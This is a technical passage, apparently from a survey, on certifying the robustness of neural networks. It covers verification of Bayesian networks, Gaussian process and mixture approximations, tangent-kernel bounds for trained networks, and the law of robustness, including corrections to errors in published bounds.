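We can extend the transfer inequality to show by how much. Let L(f) be the likelihood of the training labels under f, scaled so that its largest possible value is 1. Let Z be the average of L(G) over the prior. Suppose that changing every output by at most u changes the likelihood by at most ℓ·u, and let W₂ now cover a region that contains both T and the training inputs. If Z > ℓW₂, the exact posteriors satisfy

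P(change of f > δ | data) ≤ (Z · P(change of G > δ − 2t | data) + ℓW₂ + W₂²/t²) / (Z − ℓW₂).

To prove this, we weight each draw of f by its likelihood L(f). Replacing L(f) with L(G) changes the weight by at most ℓW₂ on average, and the transfer fails with probability at most W₂²/t². Dividing by the average of L(f), which is at least Z − ℓW₂, gives the result.

With a single training label of 0, a prior output with variance 1 and label noise with standard deviation 0.1, Z is about 0.1 and ℓ is about 6.1. If W₂ = 0.01 and t = 0.1, the transfer terms alone add up to about 1.8, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing them to 1% would require a width of about 38 million at rate m^(−1/2), compared with 10⁴ before conditioning. With ten such labels at inputs whose outputs are independent under the prior, Z would be about 10⁻¹⁰ and the required width more than 10²⁶.

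The size of the transfer terms depends heavily on the likelihood. For one label in a two-class problem with a logistic likelihood, Z = 1/2 and ℓ = 1/4, so the terms are only 2.5% at W₂ = 0.01. But Z shrinks as the number of labels grows. The argument is crude because it allows for the whole difference between the priors to fall on the few functions that fit the data. A proof that compares the posteriors directly might give a much tighter bound.

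If the labels contain no noise, the inequality gives no bound. The likelihood is zero for every function that does not fit every label exactly, so no finite ℓ exists. Two priors can then be very close and still lead to different posteriors.

Published results on exact posteriors are limited. Basteri and Trevisan cite 2020 work by Hron and colleagues on the exact posterior of wide networks, and propose investigating whether its arguments can be combined with their own explicit bounds. Trevisan (2023) discussed posterior bounds in a seminar at Bocconi University, *Gaussian Processes as Approximations of Random Neural Networks*. According to his note on the talk, *Analysis and Applied Mathematics Department Seminars*, the bounds extend to the exact posterior if the likelihood is sufficiently regular. The work he based the talk on compares networks at a finite list of inputs, so this extension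 does not by itself certify a region. None of the supremum bounds in the table of rates covers a posterior.

Approximate posteriors need their own comparison with a Gaussian process or a mixture of Gaussian processes. Networks trained by gradient descent need separate theorems, such as those in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, which build on Trevisan's bound for networks at initialization.

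## Certifying a finite Bayesian network directly

We can also certify a Bayesian network without comparing it with a Gaussian process. Each draw from its posterior is an ordinary network that a verifier can check. This approach doesn't require wide layers, and some of its methods work worse as the number of weights grows.

### The sampled network and the averaged prediction

Let S be the set of acceptable outputs, and call a list of weights safe if the network with those weights maps every input in T into S. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability that the weights are safe, while decision robustness concerns only the average output.

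For class probabilities, the first property can imply the second. Suppose 90% of the posterior's networks give the predicted class a probability of at least 0.6 everywhere in T. The other 10% give it at least 0, so the average is at least 0.54, which is more than half, and the label can't change. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) uses an inequality of this kind. The inequality requires nonnegative outputs, because otherwise a few networks with large negative outputs could make the average arbitrarily low.

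The average can also be robust when no single network is. Suppose half the networks give the correct class a probability of 0.4 at one input in T and 0.9 everywhere else, while the other half do the same at a different input. Every network then has an adversarial example, but the average never falls below 0.65.

### Verifying a sample of networks

The simplest method draws n networks from the posterior, runs a verifier on each and counts how many are safe. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share is within θ of the true probability, with confidence 1 − β, if

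n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2θ²).

Estimating the fraction of the posterior that is safe to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 sampled networks, however many weights each has. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 18,445. If every sampled network is safe, the test described earlier for random inputs needs only 300 networks to show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of the posterior is safe.

*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* uses a sequential version that stops early when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Its experiments set both the error and the chance of exceeding it to 0.075, which requires at most 292 networks. About 180 are enough if the probability is clearly above 0.9.

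The verifier limited what these experiments could certify. The certified network had 512 hidden units and classified only ones and sevens, and the region covered a small part of each image. The experiments on all ten digits and on a traffic-sign network with over four million weights used attacks instead. Those results estimate how many networks withstand a particular attack, which can be more than the number that are safe.

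Sampling can certify the average prediction too. For each sampled network, a verifier computes a lower bound on the probability of the correct class over T. With 738 sampled networks, we can be at least 95% confident that the mean of these bounds, minus 0.05, is a lower bound on the posterior average of that probability throughout T. If the deployed system averages a fixed set of networks, verifying all of them eliminates the sampling error.

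### Covering the safe weights with boxes

To get a bound on probabilistic robustness that holds with certainty, Wicker and colleagues draw one set of weights from the posterior and build a box around it, in which each weight can vary by a fixed number of its posterior standard deviations. They then propagate intervals for both the inputs and the weights through the network. When a weight and the value it multiplies each lie in an interval, their smallest and largest products occur at combinations of the endpoints. If the final interval lies inside S, every network in the box is safe.

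The usual approximate posterior treats the weights as independent Gaussians, so the probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight. Adding up the probabilities of non-overlapping safe boxes gives a lower bound on probabilistic robustness.

For example, take the network w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), where both weights have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Let x range from 0.9 to 1.1, and let outputs between 0.5 and 1.6 be safe. A box that extends two standard deviations on either side of the means contains weights from 0.8 to 1.2. The hidden unit then lies between 0.72 and 1.32 and the output between 0.576 and 1.584, so every network in the box is safe. The probability of drawing a network in the box is 0.954², or about 91%, while the true probability of drawing a safe network is about 99.8%. The certified probability is lower because it excludes safe combinations outside the box, such as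 w₁ = 1.25 and w₂ = 0.8.

In 2023, Wicker and colleagues extended the method to upper bounds and averaged predictions. To bound an average, they multiply the worst output in each box by the box's probability and assume the worst possible output for the rest of the posterior. If the boxes hold 90% of the posterior and the correct class has a probability of at least 0.7 in all of them, its average probability is at least 0.63. Regression outputs have no worst possible value, so the contribution from weights outside the boxes needs a separate bound.

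### What happens with many weights

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that the probability that the weights all lie in a box shrinks exponentially with the number of weights. A Gaussian weight has a 99.73% chance of being within three standard deviations of its mean, but 1,000 independent Gaussian weights have only about a 7% chance of all being within that range.

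A digit classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units has 101,770 weights and biases. To contain half the posterior, a box must extend about 4.5 standard deviations either side of each one's mean. Suppose 100 pixels of an image equal 1, the rest equal 0, and every weight has standard deviation σ. The value entering a hidden unit then has a posterior standard deviation of 10σ, but the box lets it move 450σ from its mean because all the relevant weights can shift in the same direction. The verifier must therefore cover combinations of weights that the posterior almost never produces.

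This is manageable only if the posterior is very narrow. In the digit classifiers from the 2020 experiments, the standard deviation was about 0.00001, so 450σ was only 0.0045 and the networks were nearly deterministic.

Using more boxes doesn't solve the problem. Wicker and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the number of samples must grow quadratically with the number of hidden units, but Batten and colleagues argue that it must grow exponentially with the number of weights if the boxes stay the same size. Batten and colleagues are right for boxes of fixed width, because the share of the posterior in each box shrinks exponentially with the number of weights.

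### Errors in published bounds

Batten and colleagues also found an error in the code behind the 2020 results. For each weight, the code computed the share of that weight's distribution covered by all the boxes together, then multiplied these shares across weights. The correct method multiplies the weights' shares within each box, then adds the products across boxes.

For example, suppose there are two weights, each positive or negative with probability 1/2. One safe box contains the cases where both are positive, and another contains the cases where both are negative. Each box has probability 1/4, so the correct bound is 1/2. The faulty code would return 1 because the boxes together cover the full range of each weight. Its results were overestimates, so they were not valid certificates.

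Correcting the code had a large effect. For a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, Wicker and colleagues had reported an average bound within 5% of an estimate from sampled networks. Batten and colleagues obtained an average bound of only 22% with the corrected code.

The 2023 results also need recomputing. For aircraft collision avoidance, Wicker and colleagues reported a robustness above 0.98 on 74% of 1.8 million input regions. They used five boxes of 2.5 standard deviations and Gaussian posteriors over about 5,000 weights. But five boxes of this size contain less than 10⁻²⁶ of the posterior, so the published formula can't produce these bounds with the published settings. The same calculation rules out their reported bounds for digits and traffic signs. Either the paper misdescribes the settings or the code contains an error, perhaps the same one.

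This objection doesn't affect their results for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that represents the posterior by a finite set of sampled networks. The boxes have zero width there, and each sampled network counts for its share of the set.

### Choosing better boxes

Batten and colleagues propagate bounds the same way but choose the boxes differently. They start with a small box around each draw and enlarge it until the verifier can no longer prove it safe. A second version uses the network's gradient to expand the box further in directions that should not reduce the margin. For instance, a weight that feeds an inactive ReLU can move somewhat in either direction without affecting the output. On one image, using the gradient raised the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%.

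The table compares the corrected 2020 method with the gradient-guided one, using the same number of verifier calls for both. The bounds are averages over test images, and the weight counts follow from the layer sizes.

| Network | Weights | Change per input value | Fixed boxes | Gradient-guided boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 layer of 128 | 102,000 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 58.4% |
| Digits, 1 layer of 512 | 407,000 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 37.3% |
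| Digits, 2 layers of 256 | 269,000 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 512 | 670,000 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 1.9 million | 0.001 | 0% | 0% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 50, wider posterior | 42,000 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 71.8% |
| Digits, 2 layers of 150, wider posterior | 142,000 | 0.001 | 49.8% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, last three layers Bayesian | not stated | 0 | 22.0% | 35.6% |

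The improvement is substantial for networks with one hidden layer, but most of the input regions are tiny. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The CIFAR-10 result allows no change to the input, so it only bounds the probability that a sampled network classifies the original image correctly. The two wider posteriors are still narrow, with standard deviations of about 0.001.

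The bounds also vary widely between images, which the averages don't show. For a network with one layer of 256 units, 89.1% of correctly classified images had a bound either above 99.9% or below 0.1%. A low bound doesn't prove that the network is fragile, and for most networks Batten and colleagues found a gap between their bounds and estimates from sampled networks.

These appear to be the tightest deterministic bounds on probabilistic robustness so far. Verifying sampled networks is usually more practical for large posteriors because the required number of samples doesn't depend on the number of weights, but there is a small chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

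### What the approximate posterior leaves out

Both approaches certify the distribution the user supplies, which is rarely the exact posterior. Variational inference usually fits independent Gaussians to the weights and so ignores correlations between them. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes no such assumption, but it only approaches the exact posterior as the number of samples grows.

The choice of approximate inference method can change the certificate considerably. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* compares three methods on networks of similar accuracy. As the input region grew, the estimated robustness fell gradually with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and variational inference, but dropped abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches weights off. Almost all the networks sampled with dropout therefore failed at about the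 same perturbation size, which suggests that dropout may understate the model's uncertainty.

Suppose the probabilities that the approximate and exact posteriors assign to any set of weights differ by at most τ. A certified robustness probability of 0.97 under the approximation then implies at least 0.97 − τ under the exact posterior. But τ is generally unknown, so this bound rarely gives a usable number.

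If the deployed system draws its weights from the approximate posterior, that is the right distribution to certify. But if the user wants to know how likely a safe network is given the data, the error in the approximation matters. If that error is ignored, a user could get a better certificate by making the approximate posterior narrower around a safe network, without any new evidence that this network is right.

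### Approximating the network by a mixture of Gaussian processes

*Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) uses Gaussian processes without requiring wide layers. Its method also allows weights to be correlated or have different distributions, so it applies to trained Bayesian networks.

A single Gaussian process is often a poor match for a narrow network. For example, suppose the output is w·h, where w is a standard Gaussian and the hidden value h is 1 or 3 with equal probability. The output is then an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviations 1 and 3, which is not Gaussian.

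Adams and colleagues replace the continuous distribution of the network's hidden values with a finite number of points, each with its own probability. They pass these points through the activation function exactly. The next layer's Gaussian weights turn each point into a Gaussian, so the points together produce a Gaussian mixture. The method repeats this at every layer and bounds the Wasserstein distance that the replacements introduce.

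Approximating one standard Gaussian hidden value by two points at ±0.80 gives a root-mean-square error of 0.60, while eight well-chosen points reduce it to about 0.19. When many hidden values vary independently, the same accuracy requires far more points. Adams and colleagues prove that enlarging the mixture can make the error as small as desired, although the amount of computation grows with depth. In their experiments, relatively small mixtures were usually accurate. For example, a mixture of ten components approximated a trained network with 64 hidden units.

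The guarantee covers only a finite set of inputs chosen in advance. At those inputs, the transfer inequality from the previous section applies, with the mixture in place of the Gaussian process. But the network's output could still spike between two of them.

Covering a region would also require a bound on how much the network can change between the chosen inputs. A fine grid might make this practical for a network with two input dimensions, but with 784 pixels even the coarsest grid would have far too many points. The method is useful for studying a network's predictions or choosing a prior, but it does not by itself certify output change over T.

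### Does averaging make adversarial gradients vanish?

The methods above check one Bayesian network at a time. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Wicker and colleagues (2020) claimed more generally that the average gradient an attacker would follow is zero under ideal conditions, which include infinite width, unlimited data and perfect training.

Real data often lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Along this surface, a perfectly trained network has the lowest possible loss, so the loss has no slope. In directions that lead off the surface, the data don't determine the slope, and it varies between networks drawn from the posterior. If positive and negative slopes are equally likely, they cancel when averaged over these networks.

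After the linear process g·x is conditioned on its value at (1, 0), its average is constant in the second direction, but almost every individual draw still varies in that direction. So even an exact cancellation wouldn't show whether a single network drawn from the posterior is robust.

For a nonlinear network, a zero gradient at x* also guarantees much less than a bound over T. The slope can become large a short distance away, as in Goodfellow's staircase example, and an attacker may be able to find a harmful input without using gradients.

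In experiments on finite networks, Carbone and colleagues found that the components of the average gradient approached zero as the number of posterior samples grew, and fell faster with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than with variational inference. Some decrease is expected whenever independent gradients partly cancel. The average of 100 independent mean-zero gradients, for instance, is typically a tenth the size of a single one. But many attacks on a box use only the sign of each component, so they take a full-sized step even when the gradient is tiny.

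In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested the broader claim that Bayesian networks are inherently robust. They attacked both the label from the averaged prediction and systems that use the network's uncertainty to detect adversarial examples or unfamiliar kinds of input. Relatively simple attacks were highly effective, even on networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so the crude approximations in variational inference can't be the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues also found conceptual and experimental errors in earlier studies that had reported inherent robustness.

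These attacks show that the theorem's conclusion can't be assumed for networks in use. They don't contradict the theorem, because no real network meets its conditions. Some of the studies that Wicker and colleagues cite suggest that Bayesian networks may still be harder to attack than comparable ordinary ones, but a user who needs a guarantee has to verify the particular network and region.

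## Carrying the bound through gradient-descent training

Most networks are trained by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on the training data. If the layers are very wide, the weights can move so little that there is a formula for the trained network. With that formula, a bound on how much the network's output can change takes a few lines to prove.

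### The tangent kernel and lazy training

Let Φ(x) be the gradient of the output at x with respect to all the weights, evaluated at initialization. If training changes the weights by a vector w, then to first order

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + w·Φ(x),

where f₀ is the initial network. The right side is linear in the weights but not in x. The neural tangent kernel is the dot product Θ(x, y) = Φ(x)·Φ(y). In a finite network it depends on the initial weights, but it approaches a fixed function as the width grows.

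Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, study a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units,

f(x) = √(2/m) · (v₁ReLU(w₁·x) + … + v_mReLU(w_m·x)),

in which all weights start as standard Gaussians. Each unit contributes an amount of order 1/√m. If the weights of every unit move by about 1/√m in a helpful direction, these small changes add up to an output change of order 1. The error of the linear approximation shrinks as m grows, because each unit moves less. Researchers call this regime lazy training.

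Suppose gradient descent minimizes the squared error in very small steps, and let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. Let y contain the n training labels, f(X) the outputs at the training inputs, and q(x) the tangent kernel values between x and each training input. The output then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −q(x)ᵀ(f(X) − y).

In the infinite-width limit, the tangent kernel stays the same throughout training, so this equation is linear and has an exact solution. Let Θ, without arguments, be the matrix of tangent kernel values among the training inputs. If it is invertible, the network converges to

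f(x) = f₀(x) + q(x)ᵀΘ⁻¹(y − f₀(X)),

which fits every label exactly.

### Why gradient descent doesn't sample the posterior

The only randomness in this formula comes from the initial network f₀. Since f₀ is a Gaussian process in the limit, so is the trained network, with mean q(x)ᵀΘ⁻¹y. The posterior mean has the same form, but with the initial network's covariance kernel K instead of the tangent kernel.

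The two processes agree if gradient descent trains only the output layer, because the tangent kernel is then equal to K. Each trained network is in that case an exact draw from the posterior for labels without noise. Training the hidden layer as well adds a second part to the tangent kernel. For the ReLU network above and two inputs of length one at an angle β,

K(x, y) = (sin β + (π − β) cos β)/π,

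Θ(x, y) = (sin β + 2(π − β) cos β)/π.

For a single training input with label 1 and a test input 60 degrees away, the posterior at the test input has mean 0.61 and standard deviation 0.793, while networks trained by gradient descent have mean 0.47 and standard deviation 0.805. Their variance can never be below the posterior variance, because the posterior weights the training outputs to predict f₀(x) as accurately as possible, and gradient descent weights them differently.

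The 2018 theorem of Cardelli and colleagues applies to any Gaussian process, so it can also certify an infinitely wide trained network if its constants come from the trained process. Cardelli and colleagues computed κ from the prior, which is valid for conditioning because conditioning never increases kernel distance. Gradient descent can increase it, so this shortcut doesn't work for networks trained that way. In the example with one training input, gradient descent raises the kernel distance between that input and its close neighbors by about 1.3%.

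### A deterministic bound on the trained network

Subtracting the initial function f₀ from the network's output makes the output zero at initialization, which leaves no randomness. Kim and Yang (2023), in *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network*, instead multiply the output by a fixed factor, which can make the initial function as small as desired.

The trained network is then f(x) = w·Φ(x). Gradient descent moves the weights only along the gradients at the training inputs, so w is a sum a₁Φ(x₁) + … + a_nΦ(x_n). Fitting the labels requires a = Θ⁻¹y, and the squared length of w is therefore aᵀΘa = yᵀΘ⁻¹y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

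|f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y) · |Φ(x) − Φ(x*)|.

The largest value of the right side over T is a certificate that holds with certainty if the network is infinitely wide, the loss is squared error, the training steps are very small, Θ is invertible and training starts from zero.

The first factor is the total distance the weights move during training. For 100 mutually orthogonal training inputs, half labeled 1 and half labeled −1, this distance is 7.7. A network with 784 inputs and 10,000 hidden units has 7.85 million weights, which initially form a vector of length about 2,800, so training would move them by less than 0.3% of that length.

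Labels that change quickly between neighboring inputs make the first factor large. For two training inputs at an angle of 0.01 radians, it is 0.71 if both labels are 1, but 24.7 if one is 1 and the other is −1. The feature distance between the two inputs is 0.081, so in the second case the bound on the output change between them is exactly 2. The bound can't be improved here, since the outputs are 1 and −1.

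The certificate also holds if training stops early, because the weights of the linearized network only move farther from their starting point as training continues. If the network's initial output f₀ isn't zero, the certificate uses y − f₀(X) in place of y and adds a bound on how much f₀ can change near the input.

### What ReLU does to the bound on small regions

Bietti and Mairal prove that, for the ReLU network above and any two nonzero inputs,

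|Φ(x) − Φ(y)| ≤ √(r · |x − y|) + 2|x − y|,

where r is the length of the shorter input. They also prove that no bound proportional to |x − y| exists. The formula for the tangent kernel confirms this. For inputs of length one, the squared feature distance is 4 − 2Θ(x, y), which is about 2β/π for a small angle β. The feature distance is therefore about 0.80 · √β, and making the region 100 times smaller reduces the bound only tenfold.

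This happens because turning the input by an angle β switches a share β/π of the ReLU units on or off. The gradient with respect to such a unit's hidden weights jumps between zero and a nonzero vector, however small β is. The squared feature distance adds up these jumps, so it grows in proportion to β.

But the trained network's output need not change this fast. One example is the earlier set of 100 training inputs at right angles to each other, with x* at right angles to all of them. The tangent kernel can be written as cos β plus a second term that is the same for opposite inputs. These second terms nearly cancel because half the labels are 1 and half are −1, leaving a function close to a linear one with slope 5.9.

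| Distance from x* | Bound | Largest actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.059 |
| 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.0059 |

The bound has to cover every function w·Φ(x) with the same length of w, and Bietti and Mairal show that some of these have arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants. For a small region, it is better to bound the particular function that training found. This function is a weighted sum of kernel values, like the posterior mean of a Gaussian process, so the straight-line bounds and branch and bound described earlier also work for it.

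Other designs avoid the square root. If only the output layer trains, the feature distance is at most |x − y|. If the activation is smooth, the gradients have no jumps, so over a small region the feature distance is again proportional to the input change.

Depth makes the problem worse for ReLU. The recursion that Bietti and Mairal give for L hidden layers yields a feature distance of about √(L(L + 1)β/π). The weights of a deeper network also need to move less to fit the same labels, which cancels part of this growth. For a single training input with label 1, the bound becomes √(Lβ/π), so it is about 3.2 times as large with ten hidden layers as with one.

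Bietti and Mairal warn that a finite network and its linearization do not belong to the function space that these results describe. For ReLU, the linearization of a finite network is discontinuous, because its output jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. The jumps shrink as the width grows, but a proof for a finite network has to account for them.

### Results for trained networks of finite width

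*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, by Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, bounds the distance between a finite trained network and its Gaussian process limit. Both layers start with standard Gaussian weights and train by continuous gradient descent on the squared error. The theorem makes three further assumptions:

- The activation and its derivative are bounded and Lipschitz, which includes tanh and the sigmoid but not ReLU.
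- The matrix Θ is positive definite.
- The width is large enough relative to the smallest eigenvalue of Θ and the size of the training data.

The squared Wasserstein distance W₂² at any single test point and fixed training time is then at most of order (ln m)/m, where m is the number of hidden units. If the constant in this bound were 1, guaranteeing W₂ ≤ 0.01 would take about 117,000 hidden units. Mosig García and colleagues expect that a better proof could improve the rate, because the squared distance at initialization is only of order 1/m².

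The stated bound also contains a term that grows like t⁸. This term comes from rare initial weights for which Θ may have a tiny eigenvalue at finite width. The term's coefficient shrinks quickly with width, so Mosig García and colleagues conclude that the theorem covers training times up to any power of m.

Their proof doesn't quite support this. It first compares the network with its linearization, and then the linearization with the Gaussian process. The bound for the second comparison is of order (1 + t²)/m, but the final theorem leaves out the dependence on time. With this term restored, the error shrinks only if t grows more slowly than √m. The rate at a fixed time doesn't change.

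The theorem doesn't give the distance that the transfer inequality needs, because it applies to only one test point at a time. Even for two inputs, the distribution of each output doesn't determine how much the outputs differ. For example, two standard Gaussian outputs could always be equal or always have opposite signs. The proof uses the same initial weights for every input, so a version for several inputs at once seems possible. Mosig García and colleagues suggest that the methods Favaro and colleagues developed for networks at initialization might extend the result to whole regions.

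Their experiments used one-dimensional inputs and sigmoid units. They trained 100 networks of width 700 on two data points and another 100 of width 1,000, and plotted them against the mean and 95% interval of the Gaussian process. In a second experiment, they trained 10,000 networks at each of several widths from 2 to 256 on one data point, and found that the distance fell as the width increased. These results support the theorem but give little information about large training sets.

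Kim and Yang study the network together with its Jacobian, the vector of slopes with respect to each input value. They prove that, at initialization, the output and the Jacobian jointly approach a Gaussian process as all hidden layers grow wider. The theorem covers networks of any depth without biases, evaluated on a finite list of inputs of length one. The activation and its first two derivatives must be Lipschitz. Differentiating the kernel K gives the covariances of the slopes.

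The result gives the exact distribution of the gradient at x* in the limit, and therefore of the output change over an infinitesimal region. It doesn't bound how much the gradient varies elsewhere in T.

Kim and Yang also analyze training with a penalty on the squared length of the Jacobian at each training input. A larger kernel, which includes derivatives of the Jacobian with respect to the weights, stays constant in the infinite-width limit, so the network again follows a linear equation with an exact solution. Their experiments agree with the theory for networks of large but realistic width. The penalty acts only at the training inputs, where it encourages robustness but doesn't prove it. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound extends to this kind of training, and its first factor is then the distance the weights move under the new objective.

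*Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks* (Evangelidis and Krahmer, 2026) gives the most useful finite-width result for a region of inputs. Its bound on the local Lipschitz constant for smooth activations, mentioned earlier, holds throughout lazy training and doesn't grow with the width. A Lipschitz bound covers every input in its region, so it doesn't need a separate comparison with a Gaussian process.

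The linearization makes this plausible. The slope that training adds is at most the distance the weights move times the largest rate at which Φ(x) changes. Neither factor grows with the width if the activation is smooth, but for ReLU the second factor has no finite limit.

The bound assumes Gaussian initial weights, and it grows exponentially with depth, so it is likely to be loose for deep networks. Dirksen and colleagues give much tighter bounds for ReLU networks but leave extending them to trained networks for future work.

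### Lazy training keeps much of the initial fragility

Lazy training changes the weights very little, so it can't remove the steep slopes of the initial network. With 784 input coordinates and x* of length one, the initial gradient has a length of about 28. The 100 mutually orthogonal training inputs span 100 of the 784 directions. At a training input, training barely changes the part of the gradient in the other 684 directions, which has a length of about 26. The network outputs 1 or −1 at that input, so changing the input by about 0.04 is enough to reverse the label.

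Dirksen and colleagues cite several papers on adversarial examples in trained networks, including *Adversarial Robustness Is at Odds with Lazy Training* by Wang and colleagues (2022). They report that the key step in each paper is showing that the gradient at the input is large. These proofs, too, need assumptions about the network and the data.

Starting from zero removes the initial slopes. In the example, the label at a training input then first changes at a distance of about 0.16, four times as far as before, though the Cauchy–Schwarz bound certifies only 0.024. The slope from fitting the labels remains, and at about 0.59 · √n it grows with the number of training inputs, n. With 10,000 training inputs at right angles, which requires at least 10,000 input dimensions, a change of 0.017 reverses the label.

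Once a lazily trained network has more weights than it needs, extra width improves robustness averaged over inputs, while extra depth improves it only under certain initializations. This average doesn't certify robustness at any particular x*.

### The law of robustness

The law of robustness gives a lower limit on the slope of a network that fits the labels. Its original form, a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, is that a network with one hidden layer of m units that fits n random labels should have a Euclidean Lipschitz constant at least of order √(n/m). If it holds, a constant of order 1 would require about as many hidden units as labels. Since each unit has d input weights, that means about d times as many weights as labels.

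Dirksen and colleagues report that Bubeck and Sellke later proved the law for a broad class of models, including many besides neural networks. They add that the proof covers only the Euclidean norm, and that the law might not apply to models that fit the labels only approximately.

*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves a version of the law without limiting the size of the weights. If n is sufficiently large compared with d · ln n, then with high probability every exact fit by a single hidden unit with any Lipschitz activation has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √n over the unit sphere. When d is larger than n by a constant factor, a linear function can fit the labels with a slope of at most 2√n, so no general lower bound for that case can exceed order √n.

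The law can rule out a small global constant, but it can't certify anything, since a network with enough units may still be fragile. It also doesn't apply to each region separately, so a network can be steep elsewhere and nearly flat around x*.

For training inputs at right angles, n hidden units are indeed enough. The network

f(x) = y₁ReLU(2x·x₁ − 1) + … + y_nReLU(2x·x_n − 1)

outputs the correct label at every training input. No more than three of its units can be active at once for inputs of length one or less, because each active unit requires x·x_i > 1/2 and the squares of these products add up to at most 1. The slope is therefore at most 2√3, or about 3.5, for any n. With labels of 1 and −1, no change smaller than 0.29 can reverse the label at a training input.

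Lazy training doesn't produce this solution, even at infinite width. The trained network's slope is 0.59 · √n, which is of the same order as the √n slope a linear function would need. Under the law, wide networks can be smooth, but whether they are depends on which of the many exact fits the training method produces.

It also depends on the activation. The slope of order √n comes from the cos β term in the tangent kernel, and this term disappears if the activation gives the same value for z and −z. For example, replace ReLU(z) with the absolute value |z| and rescale the output so that the kernel becomes

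Θ(x, y) = (2/π) · (2u · arcsin u + √(1 − u²)), with u = cos β.

For the same kind of training set, with equally many labels of 1 and −1, one can then show that the network's label stays the same within 45 degrees of each training input, for any n. The drawback is that such a network always gives x and −x the same output.

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) study this question for tangent-kernel models in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*. A law that depends only on the number of weights and labels gives the same bound for ReLU and the absolute value, whereas an analysis of the kernel can tell them apart. The training inputs in the example are much easier to separate than real data, so its numbers don't apply to image classifiers.

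### When the network learns features

In lazy training, the features Φ(x) keep their initial values. In practice, networks often learn new features, as the hidden weights move far enough to change which patterns the units respond to. Bietti and Mairal consider it unclear whether lazy training describes leading deep networks, though they cite some evidence that it may be relevant early in training and for the outermost layers.

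The Cauchy–Schwarz bound can be false once the features change. For example, the network f(x) = v·w·x has a single input and two weights that both start at 0.1. Training it to output 1 at x = 1 moves both weights to 1, a total distance of 1.27. At initialization, Φ(x) = (0.1x, 0.1x), so the bound for a unit change of input is 1.27 × 0.141 ≈ 0.18. Adding the initial slope of 0.01 gives 0.19, but the true slope is 1 because the features grew with the weights.

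The argument becomes sound if we replace the initial feature distance with the largest feature distance for any weights on the straight line between the initial and the trained network. In the example, this gives a valid bound of 0.01 + 1.27 × 1.41 ≈ 1.8. But finding that maximum means bounding a family of networks over T, and it would usually be easier to run a verifier on the trained network alone.

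The mean-field regime gives a theory of feature learning at infinite width. It averages the output over the m hidden units, using a factor of 1/m instead of 1/√m, so each unit's weights have to move by order 1 to change the output by order 1. Training still has a limit as the width grows, but the weights follow a nonlinear equation and the tangent kernel changes during training, so the formula for the trained network and the bound based on it no longer apply.

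*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) studies stochastic gradient descent in this regime. It bounds the effective width of the solution and identifies a quantity that controls the solution's Lipschitz constant. A bound on effective width alone would not be enough for a certificate, because even one ReLU unit can have an arbitrarily large slope.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) instead models how the Lipschitz constant evolves during training. It uses stochastic differential equations, which combine a predictable drift with random noise. Three influences drive the constant in this model:

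- The average gradient step can increase or decrease the norms of the weight matrices.
- The noise from using small batches of data moves these norms at random.
- The same noise also has a systematic effect, because a matrix norm is a curved function of the matrix entries.

The model's predictions closely matched experiments, including on the effects of batch size, initialization and noisy labels. The model can help explain why one training run produces a smoother network than another, but it does not give an upper bound for a particular network.

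A guarantee is possible if the training method limits how far the weights can go. For networks with one hidden layer and a Lipschitz activation, a learning rate that eventually decays fast enough can keep the network's Lipschitz constant below a chosen value, if that value is large enough. The permitted step sizes depend on the training data. The guarantee does not require lazy training, but it covers only shallow networks and bounds only the global Lipschitz constant.
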